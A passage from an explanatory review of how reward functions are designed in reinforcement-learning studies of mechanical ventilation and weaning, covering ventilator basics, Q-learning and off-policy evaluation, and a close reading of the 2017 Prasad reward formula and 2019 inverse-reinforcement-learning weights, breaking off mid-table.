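# Reward design in reinforcement-learning studies of mechanical ventilation and weaning

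## Ventilators, weaning, and how a reward becomes a treatment policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions, guided only by numerical rewards. Since 2017, researchers have applied it to the records of intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilators, aiming to advise on when to take a patient off the machine, how deeply to sedate them, and how to set the machine in the meantime. Most of these studies used MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Each team first had to put into numbers what counts as good care. One might subtract a point for every hour on the ventilator, while another might add 100 for a patient who survives and subtract 100 for one who dies. The program then looks for the treatment that earns the most points, so the point values amount to a clinical judgement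 about which harms matter more.

### What a ventilator does

In invasive mechanical ventilation, a machine pushes gas into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe and lets it flow out again, taking over some or all of the work of the breathing muscles. Clinicians can adjust many settings, but most studies that recommend settings control the same three. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in (0.21 in room air, up to 1.0 from a ventilator). PEEP, or positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of each breath, measured in centimetres of water (cmH2O). It keeps the small air sacs from collapsing. Tidal volume is the volume of one breath, usually given in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. At 6 mL/kg, a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg gets breaths of 420 mL.

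Ventilator settings that keep a patient alive can also injure the lung. Breaths that are too large overstretch it, and lung units are damaged when they collapse and reopen with every breath. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilator-induced lung injury*, recount a classic experiment in which rats' lungs filled with fluid under high airway pressure without PEEP, but not under the same pressure with a PEEP of 10 cmH2O. Current practice limits tidal volume to about 6 mL/kg, which lowered mortality in major trials. Li and colleagues consider this figure a safe baseline that does not suit every patient.

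Clinicians give intubated patients sedatives and painkillers to control pain, help them tolerate the tube and keep their vital functions stable. Early in severe lung failure, deep sedation also suppresses breathing efforts strong enough to injure the lung. But the diaphragm wastes when it does no work, and a heavily sedated patient cannot show that she can breathe unaided. In one trial of 128 patients, daily pauses in sedation shortened ventilation by more than two days (Burns, Bosma and colleagues, 2026, *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*).

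### How clinicians judge readiness

Weaning means reducing and then ending ventilator support as the patient recovers. It takes up roughly 40% of all time on invasive ventilation. Clinicians usually begin with a daily screen. In Burns and colleagues' version, the original illness should be improving, the circulation should be stable on little or no drug support, and the patient should start breaths unaided and be able to cough. Arterial oxygen saturation should be above 90% with FiO2 below 0.5 and PEEP below 10 cmH2O.

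A patient who passes the screen goes on to a spontaneous breathing trial, in which she breathes with little or no help, typically for 30 to 120 minutes. If the trial goes well and she seems able to keep her airway clear, the team removes the tube (extubation). If she cannot cope without the tube, the team has to put it back (reintubation).

None of these tests is very accurate. The best-studied index divides the breathing rate by the tidal volume, on the reasoning that a patient who is failing takes fast, shallow breaths. A meta-analysis of 48 studies found that its sensitivity for successful extubation was 83% but its specificity was only 58%, so the index passes many patients who will fail.

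Practice is also looser than the protocol suggests, which matters for any program that learns from records of practice. In *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries*, Pham, Heunks and colleagues (2023) followed 5,869 patients in 2017 and 2018, all on a ventilator for at least two days. Of those who came off the ventilator, 31% never had a formal breathing trial. Among patients with at least one attempt to separate them from it, the median delay between meeting the basic criteria and the first attempt was one day, but 22% waited five days or more. Moderate or deep sedation on the day a patient first met the criteria was associated with longer delays, even after adjustment for how ill the patient was.

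### Too late and too early

The harms of delaying weaning accumulate by the day. In *Perpetual observational study of the clinical and microbiological epidemiology of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, Jackson, Hernandez Padilla and colleagues (2026) found that 17.1% of ventilated patients in 25 European intensive-care units developed pneumonia between 2022 and 2024, or 18.6 cases per 1,000 ventilator days. Of the patients with pneumonia, 34.2% died in intensive care, compared with 29.3% of the rest. This difference is hard to interpret because pneumonia prolongs ventilation, long ventilation gives pneumonia more time to develop, and the patients who developed it differed from the others in age and reasons for admission.

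Delirium, an acute confusion with loss of attention, affects about a third of patients in general intensive care and up to 75% of those on ventilators, according to *Critical care delirium* (Kieswick and Gibbison, 2026). Sedation is one of its causes, and benzodiazepines raise the risk by about a third compared with propofol, another common sedative. Patients with delirium die about twice as often as those without, but once researchers account for severity of illness and time in coma, delirium itself seems to explain less than 1% of hospital deaths. A reward that counts only deaths would therefore give delirium almost no weight, even though it lengthens patients' stays and leaves many survivors with months of poor memory and concentration.

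No comparable rate is available for lung injury caused by the ventilator because, as Li and colleagues point out, it has no definitive diagnostic criteria. Researchers who want to penalise it have to penalise a measurable proxy, such as a large tidal volume.

Extubating patients too early also carries risks. In the study by Pham and colleagues, 13.7% of patients who had at least one extubation needed reintubation, and 29.5% of those reintubated died in intensive care. Thille and Hernández (2025), in *How should spontaneous breathing trials be performed*, give a usual range of 10 to 15%, rising above 20% in patients who are over 65, have heart or lung disease, or have spent a long time on the ventilator. Burns and colleagues put the rise in mortality after a failed extubation at eight- to tenfold. Part of that rise must be due to selection, since the frailest patients are the most likely to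 fail, but the 2025 review *Bridging the Gap* cites evidence that failure is associated with worse survival regardless of the severity of the underlying illness.

The number of extubation failures also depends on how long patients are followed after extubation. Definitions of failure use windows from 48 hours to seven days, and a longer window can only add cases, so a "reintubation penalty" may cover different events in different studies.

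A unit that never reintubates anyone is almost certainly keeping patients on ventilators too long. How much earlier clinicians can safely extubate is unsettled, and two reviews describe the same 2024 randomised trial differently. Burns and colleagues report more reintubations when clinicians combined earlier screening with an easier breathing trial. Thille and Hernández, writing only about the easier breathing trial, report faster extubation with no added risk. Both accounts can be right if the harm came from combining the two changes.

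### States, actions and rewards

To apply reinforcement learning to this problem, researchers divide each patient's stay into time steps. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. The *state* describes the patient at one step, and the *action* is what the clinicians do next. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017), the first study of weaning, described the patient with 32 numbers every ten minutes and allowed eight actions, each combining ventilator on or off with one of four levels of sedation.

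The *reward* is the number that follows each action. An intermediate reward is given at every time step, usually based on vital signs, blood gases or a severity score. A terminal reward is given once, at the end of the record, usually based on survival or death. Many rewards are sums of several terms, each with a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Prasad and colleagues set seven of these weights by hand.

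The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onwards:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they lie. Its effect depends on the length of the time step. With γ = 0.99, a penalty one day ahead keeps 79% of its size if steps are hourly and 24% if they are ten minutes long.

A *policy* is a rule that gives either an action or a probability for each action in every patient state. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Once a program has good Q-values, its policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

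Q-learning is the classic way to get them. It starts from rough guesses and corrects one guess at a time:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The "max" term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

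This example uses invented numbers. A patient is on her fourth day of ventilation for pneumonia. At 8:00 her FiO2 is 0.40, her PEEP is 6 cmH2O and she is lightly sedated. The only actions are to keep her on the ventilator for another hour or to extubate. Each hour on the ventilator gives a reward of −1, and a reintubation gives −200. Partway through learning, the Q-value of "keep ventilating" at 8:00 is −40.

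In the record, her doctors kept her on the ventilator until 9:00, so the reward is −1. For her state at 9:00, the program currently estimates −36 for keeping her on and −30 for extubating, and it uses the larger value, −30. With γ = 0.99, this hour's outcome implies a value of −1 + 0.99 × (−30) = −30.7 for the 8:00 decision, which is 9.3 higher than the old estimate of −40. With α = 0.1, the program closes a tenth of that gap, so the Q-value rises to −39.07.

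The update used −30, the value of extubating at 9:00, whether or not her doctors extubated her then. Q-learning can therefore learn a policy that differs from the one in the records. A reintubation that evening first lowers the Q-value of the step just before it. Repeated passes through the records then lower the Q-values of earlier steps, hour by hour, back to the morning's decision to extubate.

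### Learning from records alone

These studies use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy only from past records, because nobody would let an untried program extubate patients as an experiment. The program therefore can't test a doubtful estimate by trying the action, as a program that plays a board game can.

Yu and colleagues cite the proof that Q-learning with a table of values reaches the correct answer if it visits every combination of state and action infinitely often, but hospital records come nowhere near that. Doctors do not extubate patients on an FiO2 of 0.9, so the records hold almost no evidence about doing so, and the Q-value the program gives that action is close to a guess. Since the update always takes the highest available Q-value, it tends to pick guesses that are too high and spread them to earlier states. A program learning live would try the action and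 correct its estimate, but a program learning only from records cannot.

The records are also incomplete. Prasad and colleagues mention muscle weakness that leaves a patient unable to protect her airway, which chart data may not show. If doctors delayed extubation for that reason, her data could look the same as those of a patient who was extubated successfully, with nothing to explain the delay. The timing of a successful extubation is also limited evidence, because a patient extubated at noon may have been ready the day before.

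### Scoring a policy nobody has followed

The same limits apply when researchers evaluate the learned policy. They commonly use two methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how well a policy would have done if clinicians had followed it. They usually compare the learned policy with the physician policy, which is the treatment decisions found in the records.

Weighted importance sampling re-weights the patients. Those whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have acted count for more, and the others count for less. For each time step the method divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the physician policy. It multiplies these ratios over the patient's whole stay to get a weight w, and then takes a weighted average of the returns G:

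estimated value = Σ(w × G) / Σw

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that physicians extubate 20% of patients in some state and the new policy would extubate 80%. Three patients each face this one decision. The first was extubated and had a return of −20; her weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The other two stayed on the ventilator and had returns of −50 and −60; each has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The plain average of the returns is −43.3. The weighted average is −23.9, but 89% of the weight is on the first patient, so the apparently large improvement depends mostly on her return.

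Long stays make this much worse because the ratios multiply. If every hourly ratio were 0.9, a patient's weight after one day would be 0.08; with the same ratio at ten-minute steps, it would be less than one in a million. If a policy recommends only one action at each step, any patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. As a result, an evaluation that starts with thousands of patients can depend on only a few of them.

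Fitted Q evaluation avoids the multiplication. It holds the new policy fixed and learns that policy's Q-values by repeatedly fitting a regression model to all the records. The target for each recorded step is like the one in Q-learning, but it uses the Q-value of the action the new policy would choose in the next state instead of the highest Q-value there. For the patient above, if the new policy would keep her on the ventilator at 9:00, the target for 8:00 is −1 + 0.99 × (−36) = −36.6, compared with −30.7 in Q-learning. Once the Q-values settle, researchers estimate the policy's value by averaging them over the patients' first states. This method shares the weakness described in the previous section. Where the policy recommends something doctors rarely did, the regression model has to extrapolate, and the resulting estimate can look reliable even when little evidence supports it.

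In their usual form, both methods score the policy with the same reward that trained it. A high score means that the policy would collect a lot of reward, but it cannot show that the reward was worth pursuing. Values from studies with different rewards also can't be compared directly.

### A weight is an exchange rate

The simplest weaning reward subtracts 1 for each hour on the ventilator and R for each reintubation. In an invented example, extubating a patient now has a 15% chance of failing, and waiting 24 hours lowers that to 10%.

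Extubating now costs 0.15 × R on average. Waiting costs 24 for the extra hours plus 0.10 × R. Extubating now is better when

0.15 R < 24 + 0.10 R

which is to say when R is below 480. At R = 100 the two options cost 15 and 34, and the best policy extubates. At R = 1,000 they cost 150 and 124, and the best policy waits. The patient, the records and the learning method are the same in both cases. Multiplying both penalties by ten would change nothing, since only their ratio counts.

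Twenty such patients must each wait a day to spare one of them a reintubation, which adds 480 ventilator hours in total. Setting R at 480 gives one reintubation the same weight as those hours. At the European rate that Jackson and colleagues measured, 20 ventilator days would also lead to about 0.4 cases of pneumonia. Two good doctors could disagree about whether avoiding one reintubation is worth that, plus 20 more days of sedation and risk to the lungs.

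Across a unit, the weight R sets the threshold for delaying a patient. Waiting a day raises the expected reward only if it lowers the patient's risk of failure by more than 24/R. With R = 240, the policy delays patients whose risk would fall by more than 10 percentage points, while raising R to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 2.4 points and probably delays a much larger group.

The break-even penalty also depends on less visible choices. If a reintubated patient spends another 120 hours on the ventilator and the reward already subtracts 1 for each hour, the explicit penalty needed to break even drops from 480 to 360. Discounting has a larger effect. With γ = 0.99 per hour, and assuming failures immediately follow extubation, the break-even penalty falls from 480 to about 300, because a reintubation tomorrow counts for less than one today. If a team chose R = 400, adding this discounting would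 change the policy from extubating now to waiting.

Leaving a harm out of the reward is also a choice about how much that harm counts. When researchers in 2021 made survival the only reward for ventilator settings, an extra day on the machine had no effect on the reward unless it changed who lived. Every one of these studies weighs some outcomes against others, explicitly or implicitly. Who set the weights, and what treatment did the resulting policies recommend?

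## 2017: seven hand-set weights for weaning and sedation

Prasad and colleagues presented the first weaning study at a machine-learning conference in August 2017. Clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania supplied limits for safe vital signs and for extubation, which the researchers built into a reward with seven hand-set constants, C₁ to C₇. The researchers did not publish the values of the constants or the discount factor, so readers cannot work out how many hours on the ventilator they would have accepted to avoid one reintubation. Readers can still use the published formula to check which harms could have influenced the policy.

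### Patients and decisions

The team started from 8,860 admissions of adults on invasive ventilation in MIMIC-III, the third version of the Boston database. They kept only patients who spent more than 24 hours on the ventilator, which removed most people recovering from routine surgery. They also removed patients who were not successfully discharged, including all who died. That left 2,464 admissions, 1,800 for training and 664 for testing.

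Prasad and colleagues argued that most deaths in intensive care have causes other than weaning, and that a better weaning policy would be unlikely to prevent them. They defined failure as prolonged ventilation, an unsuccessful breathing trial or a reintubation during the same admission. Their reward has no term for death, and a penalty for it would never have applied because no deaths were left in the records.

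Some deaths do follow from weaning decisions, though. In the international study by Pham and colleagues, about three in ten reintubated patients died in intensive care. If the Boston patients were similar, the filter discarded about that share of those who needed reintubation. The program was trained only on failed extubations that patients survived. Clinicians can't apply the same filter, because they don't yet know who will survive.

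Nurses record heart rate several times an hour, but arterial blood samples may be hours apart, so many of the values at the ten-minute steps had to be estimated. For 12 signals the team used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves through scattered measurements and here also used the correlations between signals. For discrete values such as the sedation score, they carried the last measurement forward. The training set had about 1.5 million steps, with an average of 830 steps, or nearly six days, per admission.

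The 32 numbers describing a patient included age, weight, vital signs, ventilator settings, level of consciousness, current sedative doses, time on the ventilator and the number of intubations so far. The team converted six common sedatives to a single dosage scale to get four sedation levels. The program had eight possible actions, ventilator on or off at each of these levels. None of them changed FiO2 or PEEP or started a breathing trial.

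A short list of actions can distort a policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to intubate patients with sepsis. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and could recommend no other treatment. The excess disappeared when the team also let it recommend fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

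### A learning method with a short view

Prasad and colleagues learned their Q-values with fitted Q-iteration, which trains a regression model in rounds. In the first round, the model learns to predict the immediate reward from the state and the action. In the second, it learns to predict the Q-learning target, calculated using the first-round model's Q-values for the next state. Each later round does the same with the previous round's model.

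The team first tried ordinary Q-learning, which had not clearly converged after all 1,800 training admissions. They then tried two regression models, one a set of 50 randomised decision trees and the other a neural network. Both converged after roughly 60 iterations, and the neural network ran about four times as fast. For the final policy, they trained another 100 trees to reproduce the best action in each state, so that clinicians could see which measurements mattered most.

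The number of rounds also limits how far ahead the Q-values include rewards, because each round adds one time step. The tree-based version ran for 100 rounds, which at ten minutes a step is 16 hours and 40 minutes. Prasad and colleagues describe premature extubation as leading to reintubation within 48 to 72 hours. A reintubation on the second or third day therefore could not lower the Q-value of the decision to extubate, however large the penalty. Rewards more than ten hours ahead probably had little effect either, since the Q-values had mostly stopped changing by round 60.

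### Thresholds and constants

The Pennsylvania guidelines have two parts. For physiological stability, the patient's breathing rate should be at most 30 per minute, the heart rate at most 130 and the arterial pH at least 7.3. For oxygenation, PEEP should be at most 8 cmH2O, SpO2 at least 88% and FiO2 at most 50%. These guidelines are stricter on PEEP than the daily screen that Burns and colleagues describe, but more lenient on oxygen saturation.

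The reward at each step is the sum of a part for vital signs and a part for the ventilator. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the printed formula for vital signs is

vitals = C₁ × Σ [ σ(v − L) − σ(v − U) + ½ ] − C₂ × max(0, |v′ − v| / v − 0.2)

Here v is a vital sign now, v′ is its value at the next step, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of its desired range. The part for the ventilator depends on whether the patient is on it now and at the next step:

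off at the next step: + C₃ if on now, + C₄ if already off, − C₅ × (number of oxygenation criteria not met)

on at the next step: + C₆ if already on, − C₇ if off now

| Constant | When it applies, as printed | What the accompanying text describes |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Every step, for each vital sign | A penalty for leaving the desired range |
| C₂ | When a vital sign changes by more than 20% in one step | A penalty for sharp changes |
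| C₃ | When the patient comes off the ventilator | A large reward for successful extubation |
| C₄ | Every further step off the ventilator | No separate description |
| C₅ | Every step that leaves the patient off the ventilator with a criterion unmet | A fixed penalty for extubating outside the criteria |
| C₆ | Every further step on the ventilator, with a plus sign | A negative reward for each additional hour |
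| C₇ | When the patient goes back on the ventilator | A penalty for reintubation |

### The vital-sign terms as printed

For a vital sign well inside its range, the bracket after C₁ equals 1 − 0 + ½, or 1.5. Well outside the range, on either side, it equals 0.5. A dangerous heart rate therefore gets a smaller reward than a normal one, but never a penalty. Yet Prasad and colleagues call the term a penalty and caption their plot of it "Exceeding threshold values". If the final ½ had a minus sign, the bracket would run from +0.5 inside the range to −0.5 outside it, which would fit their description, so the plus sign could be a misprint. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) also have the plus sign when they reprint the formula in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*.

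The sign probably had little effect on the policy. Leaving the range lowers the reward by C₁ with either sign, and adding the same amount to every step changes no decision as long as the number of steps stays the same. The added amount could favor longer stays, because the reward would accumulate over more steps. But the Q-values cover less than 17 hours ahead, so this would affect them only near discharge, when most patients have presumably been off the ventilator for some time.

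The units matter more, because the curve σ rises over a span of a few units, whatever the unit is. A few beats per minute is a small change in heart rate, so a rise from 110 to 150 takes the bracket from 1.5 to 0.5, a penalty of 1. For pH, the entire range compatible with life spans about one unit. The guidelines give a lower limit of 7.3 but no upper limit. With an upper limit of 7.45, the top of the normal range, the bracket is 0.537 at a pH of 7.4 and 0.536 at a life-threatening pH of 7.0. That penalty of about 0.001 is nearly 800 times smaller than the penalty for the fast heart rate. With no upper limit, the penalty would be 0.1, still ten times smaller.

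Those figures assume that the program used vital signs in their ordinary units, but Prasad and colleagues do not report whether they rescaled them. If one unit represented 0.1 of pH, for example, the penalty for the same fall would be about 0.32, and the imbalance would largely disappear.

The penalty for sharp changes has a similar problem, and rescaling by a constant factor would not fix it because the formula uses percentage changes. A heart rate that jumps from 80 to 120 in ten minutes incurs a penalty of 0.3 × C₂. A pH of 7.4 would incur no penalty unless it fell below 5.92, which no patient survives. The penalty also applies regardless of direction, so a heart rate that falls from 150 to 100 is penalized by 0.13 × C₂ even though the patient has improved.

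### The ventilator terms as printed

The most consequential mismatch concerns C₆. Prasad and colleagues write that the program accumulates negative rewards for each additional hour on the ventilator, and their conference slides list prolonged ventilation first among the things to penalise. If C₆ is positive, however, the printed formula adds to the reward at every step on the ventilator.

The effect depends on C₄, the reward for a step off the ventilator, because only the difference between the rewards for a step on and a step off matters. In the earlier example, the patient's risk of failed extubation falls from 15% to 10% if she waits a day, which is 144 steps. This calculation sets C₄ and C₆ to 1 and ignores discounting, the limited look-ahead and the other terms. Under the formula as printed, a step on the ventilator earns as much as a step off it, so waiting loses no reward and any penalty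 for reintubation makes the policy wait. If the program subtracts C₆ instead, waiting lowers the total reward by 288, half from missed rewards and half from penalties. The policy then waits only if C₇, the penalty for reintubation, is above 5,760.

The program may not have rewarded time on the ventilator, because Prasad and colleagues never state that the constants are positive, and a negative C₆ would reconcile the formula with the text. That reading is harder to apply to the 2019 version, since Yu and colleagues kept the plus sign, called the term a cost and restricted all seven weights to values between 0 and 1. Yu, Ren and Dong reused the reward in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2020) and also described this term as a cost per hour, but they did not reprint the formula.

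The formula also adds C₃ whenever a patient comes off the ventilator, whether or not the extubation succeeds, and subtracts C₇ if she goes back on. If C₃ were larger than C₇, these two terms alone would make a failed extubation more rewarding than no extubation. The formula would also subtract C₇ for a patient's first intubation if her record began before it, because the formula does not use the count of earlier intubations.

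The text describes C₅ as a penalty for extubating a patient who does not meet the oxygenation criteria, but the formula as printed also applies it at every later step off the ventilator while any criterion remains unmet. That could be reasonable for SpO2, which still reflects how well the patient is breathing. PEEP is harder to interpret because it is a ventilator setting, so an extubated patient's values would have to come from the study's method for filling in missing data.

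The team lists failed breathing trials among the things to penalise, but the reward has no separate term for them. A failed trial could affect the reward only if the records counted it as time off the ventilator, and then starting the trial would also earn C₃. The reward has no term for sedation either, a gap that later studies of sedation addressed. Since sedatives slow breathing, the program could earn more for a dose that brought a fast breathing rate below 30, but it would earn nothing for using the lightest dose that kept the patient comfortable.

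### How far the policy agreed with doctors

On the test admissions, both versions of the program matched the doctors' ventilation decisions at about 85% of steps. On sedation, the tree-based version matched 58% of decisions and the neural network only 28%. Random guessing among the four sedation levels would match 25%. Prasad and colleagues suspected that the network had overfitted the training data, and they used the tree-based version for the rest of their analysis.

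The program agreed with the doctors on ventilation at 85% of the ten-minute steps, but a rule that simply continued each patient's current status would agree at 99.8% of steps in an average stay, which has 830 steps and only two changes of ventilator status. Disagreement at 15% of steps amounts to about 21 hours per stay. The paper doesn't report how often the program would have extubated earlier or later than the doctors did, which is what a clinician would most want to know about a weaning policy.

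The measurements with the most influence on the policy were arterial oxygen pressure, arterial pH, FiO2, oxygen flow and PEEP. Heart rate, breathing rate and SpO2 ranked low, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to their overlap with other measurements. Arterial pH ranked high although it contributes very little to the reward. A measurement can help predict whether a patient will cope without the ventilator even if it barely affects the reward, so the ranking is weak evidence of which reward terms shaped the policy.

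To judge whether the policy was better than the doctors' decisions, Prasad and colleagues sorted the 664 test admissions into six groups by how often the doctors had disagreed with it. Patients whose doctors' decisions matched the policy at every step had no reintubations. As disagreement increased, mean reward fell and the average number of reintubations generally rose. Some patients in the group with the most disagreement were intubated as many as seven times. Grouping patients by sedation decisions gave a similar but weaker pattern. They concluded that the policy on average outperformed clinical practice in keeping vital signs in range and avoiding reintubation.

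### Why better outcomes among matching patients prove little

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the groups differed in much more than whether doctors had followed the policy. A program and a doctor will usually agree on how to treat a patient who is recovering steadily from pneumonia, because the decisions are easy, and she is unlikely to need the tube again. A patient with weak muscles and unstable blood gases is harder to judge and more likely to need it again, whoever makes the decisions. Her vital signs also go out of range more often, which lowers her reward under any policy.

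Length of stay adds a further bias, because a full match requires agreement at every step and is therefore less likely over a longer stay. If the policy had an independent 85% chance of agreeing at each step, the probability of a match lasting a whole day would be below one in ten billion. Full matches must therefore have come from unusual patients on whom the program and the doctors agreed consistently. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues analysed, only 25 of 3,855 test patients received treatment that fully matched a learned policy. Those 25 stayed an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action fully matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

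Reintubation also makes disagreement between the policy and the doctors more likely. For a reintubated patient to be in the fully matching group, the policy would have had to recommend taking her off the ventilator, putting her back on and taking her off again, each at exactly the step her doctors chose. Hardly any policy would match all three decisions, so the absence of reintubations in this group is close to what we would expect anyway.

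Even a rule with no medical knowledge can produce the whole pattern this way. Suppose the rule always recommends continuing the current ventilator status. After the first intubation, it disagrees with the doctors once if the patient is extubated successfully, three times if she needs one reintubation and seven times if she needs three. Among stays of equal length, greater divergence from the rule would be associated with more reintubations, although the rule would never recommend extubating anyone.

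Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of evidence in 2018 and named the weaning study as an example of it. They trained a policy for fluids and blood-pressure drugs on records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, then plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to favour the policy. They then drew the same plots for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both gave the same U-shaped curves, and for the blood-pressure drugs the three policies were indistinguishable.

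They attributed the result to severity of illness, since sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and to how they had grouped the doses. Most of their categories covered such small doses that recommending any of them was almost the same as recommending no treatment. The confounding by severity also applies to a ventilator that is either on or off, but the dose problem does not. Their experiment shows that a useless policy can pass the same test, but not whether the weaning policy was good or bad. They advised researchers to avoid such comparisons and to have clinicians check the recommendations.

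Prasad and colleagues had acknowledged that a fair evaluation would need to correct for the bias that comes from when doctors choose to intervene. Later work still compares policies by their agreement with clinicians, but more carefully. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses multivariable regression to relate disagreement with a policy to patients' outcomes, which can adjust for recorded differences between patients but not for unrecorded ones. The paper's reason for using outcomes is a good one, since policies trained on different rewards need a common yardstick that is independent of those rewards.

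### Sensitivity to the weights

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their methods showed "considerable sensitivity to the relative weighting" of the reward's components, but they do not report which weights they varied or how much the recommendations changed. This sensitivity matters more than the printing problems, because even with a correct formula, the policy would still depend on seven numbers that they did not justify clinically.

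Some sensitivity to the weights is desirable, since a unit that considers reintubation twice as harmful should get a more cautious policy. But the clinicians' guidelines set only the thresholds and did not specify how many hours of ventilation should count as much as a reintubation or an abnormal heart rate.

Prasad and colleagues suggested estimating the weights from doctors' decisions, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues tried this on the same seven weights in 2019. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) instead restricted the choice to weights whose policies stay close to past practice and can be evaluated reliably from the records.

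## 2019–2020: inferring the weights from clinicians' decisions

Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find a policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer, from recorded decisions, a reward under which those decisions would have been good. In 2019 Yu and colleagues used the inverse method to infer the weights C₁ to C₇ in the formula of Prasad and colleagues, with each weight between 0 and 1 and all seven adding up to 1.

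Keeping the formula limits what the method can find. It has no term for depth of sedation, for example, so even if the Boston doctors had all tried to keep sedation light, the seven weights could not have reflected it. The method also treats decisions as evidence of what doctors wanted, which makes sense only if they were pursuing some consistent goal.

### A first attempt that did not converge

Yu and colleagues began with apprenticeship learning. For each component of the reward, this method calculates the average total over a stay, such as the number of steps off the ventilator. It starts with an initial set of weights, learns the best policy for them and estimates that policy's totals. It then adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the doctors' totals and the policy's, learns a new policy, and repeats until the policy's totals are close to the doctors'.

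The learned policy did not converge. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the totals, which depend on how long patients stay and how often doctors insert and remove the tube. Those depend in turn on the patient's condition, the shortage of beds and each doctor's habits, so the totals do not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. If two patients receive identical care until extubation but one then waits four extra days for a ward bed, her wait adds 576 ten-minute steps off the ventilator to the doctors' total, and the algorithm has to find weights that account for them.

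### From single decisions to weights

They switched to a Bayesian method, which looks at decisions one step at a time. For any candidate weights R, fitted Q-iteration supplies the Q-values. A Boltzmann model then converts them into the probability that a doctor would choose action a in state s:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Doctors are more likely to choose better actions, but they can make mistakes, and a higher α makes those mistakes rarer. For the patient in the earlier example, the Q-values at 9:00 were −30 for extubating and −36 for keeping her on the ventilator. Under the model, the chance that her doctors extubate is 65% with α = 0.1 and 99.8% with α = 1. Yu and colleagues do not report the α they used.

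Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded decisions O gives P(O | R), the probability of the whole record under those weights. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for the weights themselves, called the posterior:

P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) × P(R)

The team used a uniform prior, P(R), which treated all weights as equally probable before anyone looked at the records. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, and each recorded decision has a probability of 65% under the first set and 50% under the second. The posterior probability of the first set is then 57% after one decision and 93% after ten.

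The model counts every ten-minute step as a separate decision. A patient ventilated from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. contributes 72 decisions to continue ventilation, even if her doctors never reconsidered it, while extubating her contributes only one. The inferred weights therefore mostly reflect why patients' treatment stayed the same.

Nobody can calculate the posterior for every possible set of weights, so the program explores them on a grid. In the algorithm that Yu and colleagues print, it moves as follows:

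1. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random.
2. Learn new Q-values for R′ with fitted Q-iteration.
3. Calculate P(O | R′) and divide it by P(O | R).
4. Move to R′ if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.

Researchers normally collect all the points such a walk visits, because their spread shows how uncertain each weight is. The printed algorithm outputs only one set of weights, and the study reports no spread.

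The behavior of the walk depends heavily on how P(O | R) was calculated. The printed formula is a product over all steps. If it covered all 285,500 training steps, even a tiny drop in the average fit would make the ratio practically zero, and the walk would accept only moves that improved the fit. But such a product would be far too small to plot, and Yu and colleagues plot P(O | R) and describe it as a proportion. If the program used an average probability instead, a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 would give a ratio of 0.98, so the walk would accept almost any move and end at a largely random point.

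### Five sets of weights

Yu and colleagues applied the 2017 filters and then kept only patients who had received propofol, which left 707 admissions, 566 for training and 141 for testing. The eight actions again combined ventilator on or off with four levels of sedation. They cut the state from 32 numbers to 13, keeping whether the patient was on the ventilator but leaving out the current sedative dose and level of consciousness. The test admissions averaged 7.4 days and the training admissions 3.5, a difference they do not explain.

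They compared the inferred weights with equal weights and with three random sets. The last three columns of this table give the percentage of test steps at which each policy chose the same action as the doctors.

| Weights | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ | C₅ | C₆ | C₇ | Ventilation | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 99.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
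| Equal | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 99.6 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| Random 1 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 23.5 |
| Random 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 35.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
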